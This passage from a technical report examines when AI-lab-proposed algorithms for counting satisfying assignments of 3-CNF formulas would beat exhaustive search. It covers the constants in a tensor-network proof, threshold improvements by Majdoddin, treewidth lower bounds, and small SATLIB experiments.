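The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so even with C = 3, the general bound beats exhaustive search only on inputs too large to write down. The table also leaves out the polynomial factor in the running time, and it compares the bound only with exhaustive search, which is not the fastest known method. Kutzkov's algorithm for counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-CNF formula lowers the base of the running time to 1.637, which gives an exponent of 0.711n. With C = 3, the general bound would beat that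 algorithm only when n reached about 10^345.

### The constant in the tensor-network proof

For random 3-CNF formulas at the standard test density, the constant is about 600,000. Dias and Lima found it by following the parameters through Appendix D.

Most of the work comes from the terms that the recursion lists near each evaluation point. For a network with M edges, the natural logarithm of their number is about 2π√(24M²/u). Since u is at most λ/2^17, the logarithm is at least

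2π · √(24 · 2^17) · M/√λ,

which is about 16,077 · M/√λ after conversion to base 2. The factor 2^17 contributes 362 of this constant through its square root, and everything else contributes only 44. The same factor also delays the start of the recursion.

The network has at least two edges for every variable that occurs in the formula. The exponent is therefore at least 32,155 · n/√λ, and it can fall below n only if √λ exceeds 32,155, which means that

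log₂(n + m) > 1.03 · 10^9.

This holds for every formula of bounded density, including very easy ones. Harder formulas have larger networks and higher thresholds, as the table shows for 3-CNF formulas in which every variable occurs at least three times.

| Clauses per variable | Edges per variable | Exponent is at least | Below n only if log₂ n exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.26 | 45 | 725,416 · n/√λ | 5.3 · 10^11 |
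| 10 | 114 | 1,832,831 · n/√λ | 3.4 · 10^12 |

A computer could store the number 2^(1.03 · 10^9) in about 130 megabytes, but not a formula with that many variables and clauses.

For a wide range of sizes, the recursion runs but its bound is worse than exhaustive search. The recursion can start once λ reaches 131,072. At that point, the exponent in the bound is at least 89n for any formula of bounded density and about 2,000n for a random formula at the standard density.

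An algorithm can be faster than its proved bound, but the estimated number of terms is not much too high. In the largest case that Dias and Lima counted exactly, the logarithm of the actual number was 90% of the estimated logarithm. Reducing the exponent by 10% would lower the minimum for log₂(n + m) only from 1.03 billion to about 0.84 billion. Other simplifications make the published thresholds too low. Using the cruder estimate in OpenAI's proof, whose constant is about 1.7 times larger, would roughly triple the minimum.

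Majdoddin also took the constants from Appendix D and got 18,535 per edge, the same figure Dias and Lima give when they include the deeper levels of the recursion. Both analyses relied on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so they are not fully independent. With improvements that Majdoddin could justify but did not prove, the constant falls to between 106 and 134. Even then, at 4.26 clauses per variable, the method would beat the best known algorithms only once log₂(n + m) reached about 4 to 6 million.

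Nobody has calculated the corresponding constant for dense formulas. It depends on a number in the parity-check construction that OpenAI's paper doesn't specify, so the general bound could fall anywhere in the table for C, or below its last row.

### Lower thresholds for the independent algorithm

Anthropic's algorithm has smaller thresholds, and later work has reduced them much further. Each level of the algorithm's recursion squares the number of nodes in the clique sum, so removing one level roughly halves the logarithm of the required input size.

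According to Majdoddin, the original paper notes that, for formulas with one clause per variable, its bound in the number of clauses m beats exhaustive search only when log m exceeds 8,000. Szeider calculated a threshold of 2^275,616 clauses for formulas with five clauses per variable. Majdoddin then compared the algorithm with the best known counting algorithms instead of exhaustive search, and lowered the thresholds through a series of proved changes. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

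| Version | log₂ m at 1 clause per variable | log₂ m at 4.26 clauses per variable |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 33,858 | 552,042 |
| Smallest groups of nodes that the proof allows | 28,761 | 246,356 |
| Recursion starts from 128 nodes instead of 262,144 | 22,264 | 197,966 |
| Faster method for the smallest networks | 5,396 | 51,204 |
| Exact count of the bits on the links | 1,538 | 47,986 |
| Better division of clauses into clusters | 417 | 10,766 |

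For the smallest networks, the faster method merges tables two at a time with fast matrix multiplication instead of trying all settings, as the original does. This roughly halves the exponent at the bottom of the recursion and saves two levels, so the logarithm of each threshold falls by a factor of about four.

The exact count matters most for sparse formulas. A variable that occurs d times needs d − 1 equality tests between its copies, and each test adds one bit at each end. A 3-CNF formula therefore needs 2(3m − n) bits, while the original proof allows for 6m. When the formula has as many clauses as variables, the exact count is 4m.

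The last change affects how the algorithm turns a formula into a clique sum. The original division of the clauses into clusters works only if m is at least K^9, where K is the number of nodes. Majdoddin proves that a more even division exists and that a computer can find it in polynomial time. This lowers the required power of K from 9 to about 2.4 at one clause per variable.

These figures come from the leading term of the running time, so the true thresholds are somewhat higher. The remaining terms contain a constant that the original paper does not specify. Majdoddin bounds it by 810, and even a value of 2^51 would not affect the table.

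The threshold is much higher for general 3-SAT. It is about 2^(2.2 · 10^12) variables in the original construction, and Majdoddin estimates that sharper counting and the faster base case lower it to 2^(8.6 · 10^9). Most of the difference from sparse formulas comes from the parity checks, which bring the network to about 2,500 bits per variable, compared with about 4 for a formula with one clause per variable. The algorithm therefore needs a far smaller exponent per bit, and many more levels, to beat exhaustive search.

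Even with better constants, the algorithm would need very large inputs. The first level of the recursion reduces the exponent only if it handles more than 2^28 nodes, so the recursion does not help on inputs with fewer than 2^56 clauses, or about 7 · 10^16. This limit holds for any problem, however slow its best known algorithm is. For general 3-SAT, using a model that keeps only the leading terms, Majdoddin shows that no algorithm of this grid type can beat exhaustive search below about 2^6000 variables.

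### Limits of the clause-product form

Dias and Lima proved limits on the clause-product form of OpenAI's interpolation algorithm, and these limits apply to every choice of mixtures, groups and constants. Their proof uses the vanishing-product lemma, which shows that at some evaluation point the algorithm cuts at most q links, where q is the number of derivatives it computes there.

The next step connects the number of cuts to treewidth, which measures how closely a formula's variables are linked. At the point with few cuts, let g be the size of the largest group. Join two groups if some clause depends on both, and let w be the treewidth of the resulting graph. Two variables that share a clause, and whose links to it are intact, must be in the same group or in two joined groups. Replacing every group with its variables turns a tree of bags for the groups into one for the variables, with at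 most (w + 1)g variables per bag. Adding the variables with cut links to every bag accounts for the remaining pairs, so

treewidth of the formula ≤ (w + 1)g + q − 1.

The running time is exponential in g because the algorithm searches each group, and exponential in q because of the derivatives. It is also at least 2^w, even if the algorithm processes the measurements by dynamic programming instead of trying every combination.

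A random 3-CNF formula with more than three clauses per variable almost certainly has treewidth at least cn, for some constant c > 0. So q or (w + 1)g is at least cn/2. If (w + 1)g is, then w + 1 or g is at least √(cn/2). The running time is therefore at least 2^(c′√n) for another constant c′ > 0.

The requirement of more than three clauses per variable comes from an estimate. For any fixed division of the n variables into two sides, each with at least a third of them, the probability that fewer than a third of the m clauses cross it is at most 2^(−m/3). There are at most 2^n such divisions, so the probability that any of them has too few crossing clauses is at most 2^(n − m/3), which tends to 0 as n grows if m/n is fixed above 3.

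Copying the variables differently does not avoid the limit, because the copied formula always has at least the treewidth of the original. Merging the linked copies of each variable restores all the original links and cannot increase treewidth.

The inequality cannot give a lower limit much above 2^√n, because it holds when g, w and q are all about √n. Reaching that running time would require designs with about √n groups, each with very few measurements and limited links to the others. Nobody has constructed such designs or ruled them out.

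Dias and Lima also calculated the minimum number of steps at smaller sizes for the chains of two-literal clauses, which have a lower limit of 2^(c · n^(1/3)). The minimum is 2^4 steps for 100 variables, 2^8 for 1,000, 2^18 for 10,000 and 2^37 for 100,000. The exponents grow roughly as n^0.327, close to the predicted cube root.

The method can run in polynomial time only on formulas that already nearly split into separate parts. If the method evaluates each point OpenAI's way and each variable occurs a bounded number of times, every connected part of the formula can have at most on the order of (log n)³ variables. If it uses dynamic programming over the measurements, the formula's treewidth can be at most on the order of (log n)². Ordinary dynamic programming already counts in polynomial time when the treewidth is of order log n.

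These limits do not cover the parity form, where variables occur too often for the lemma to hold, or the tensor-network method, which recovers the count only modulo a power of two. Whether similar limits apply to either is an open question.

### Tests on small formulas

Dias and Lima applied the treewidth limit to standard test formulas from SATLIB, a public collection of satisfiability problems. They used the first ten satisfiable formulas of each size with about 4.26 clauses per variable. Exact treewidth is hard to compute, so they used one fast method to find a lower bound and another to find an upper bound. The last two columns show the shortest running time the limit allows if the treewidth equals the lower or the upper bound, averaged over the ten formulas.

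| Variables | Minimum treewidth | Maximum treewidth | Steps, using the minimum | Steps, using the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.9 | 14.8 | 2^4.0 | 2^4.0 |
| 50 | 19.4 | 33.8 | 2^4.4 | 2^6.0 |
| 100 | 27.0 | 67.8 | 2^5.0 | 2^8.0 |
| 250 | 40.7 | 170.9 | 2^6.0 | 2^13.0 |

At 250 variables, the lower bound guarantees only that the method takes at least 64 steps. We therefore learn almost nothing from the lower bounds about formulas of practical size, where OpenAI's algorithm would search exhaustively anyway.

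The experiments also compared exhaustive search with variable elimination, a form of plain contraction. The two methods gave matching counts for each of 100 SATLIB formulas with 20 variables and 40 random formulas of the same size. On the SATLIB formulas, elimination averaged 0.004 seconds and exhaustive search averaged 0.78 seconds.

At 50 variables, the elimination tables were too large for the program. Existing counting programs such as sharpSAT and d4 routinely solve formulas of this size by splitting them into independent parts during the search and storing the count for each solved part.
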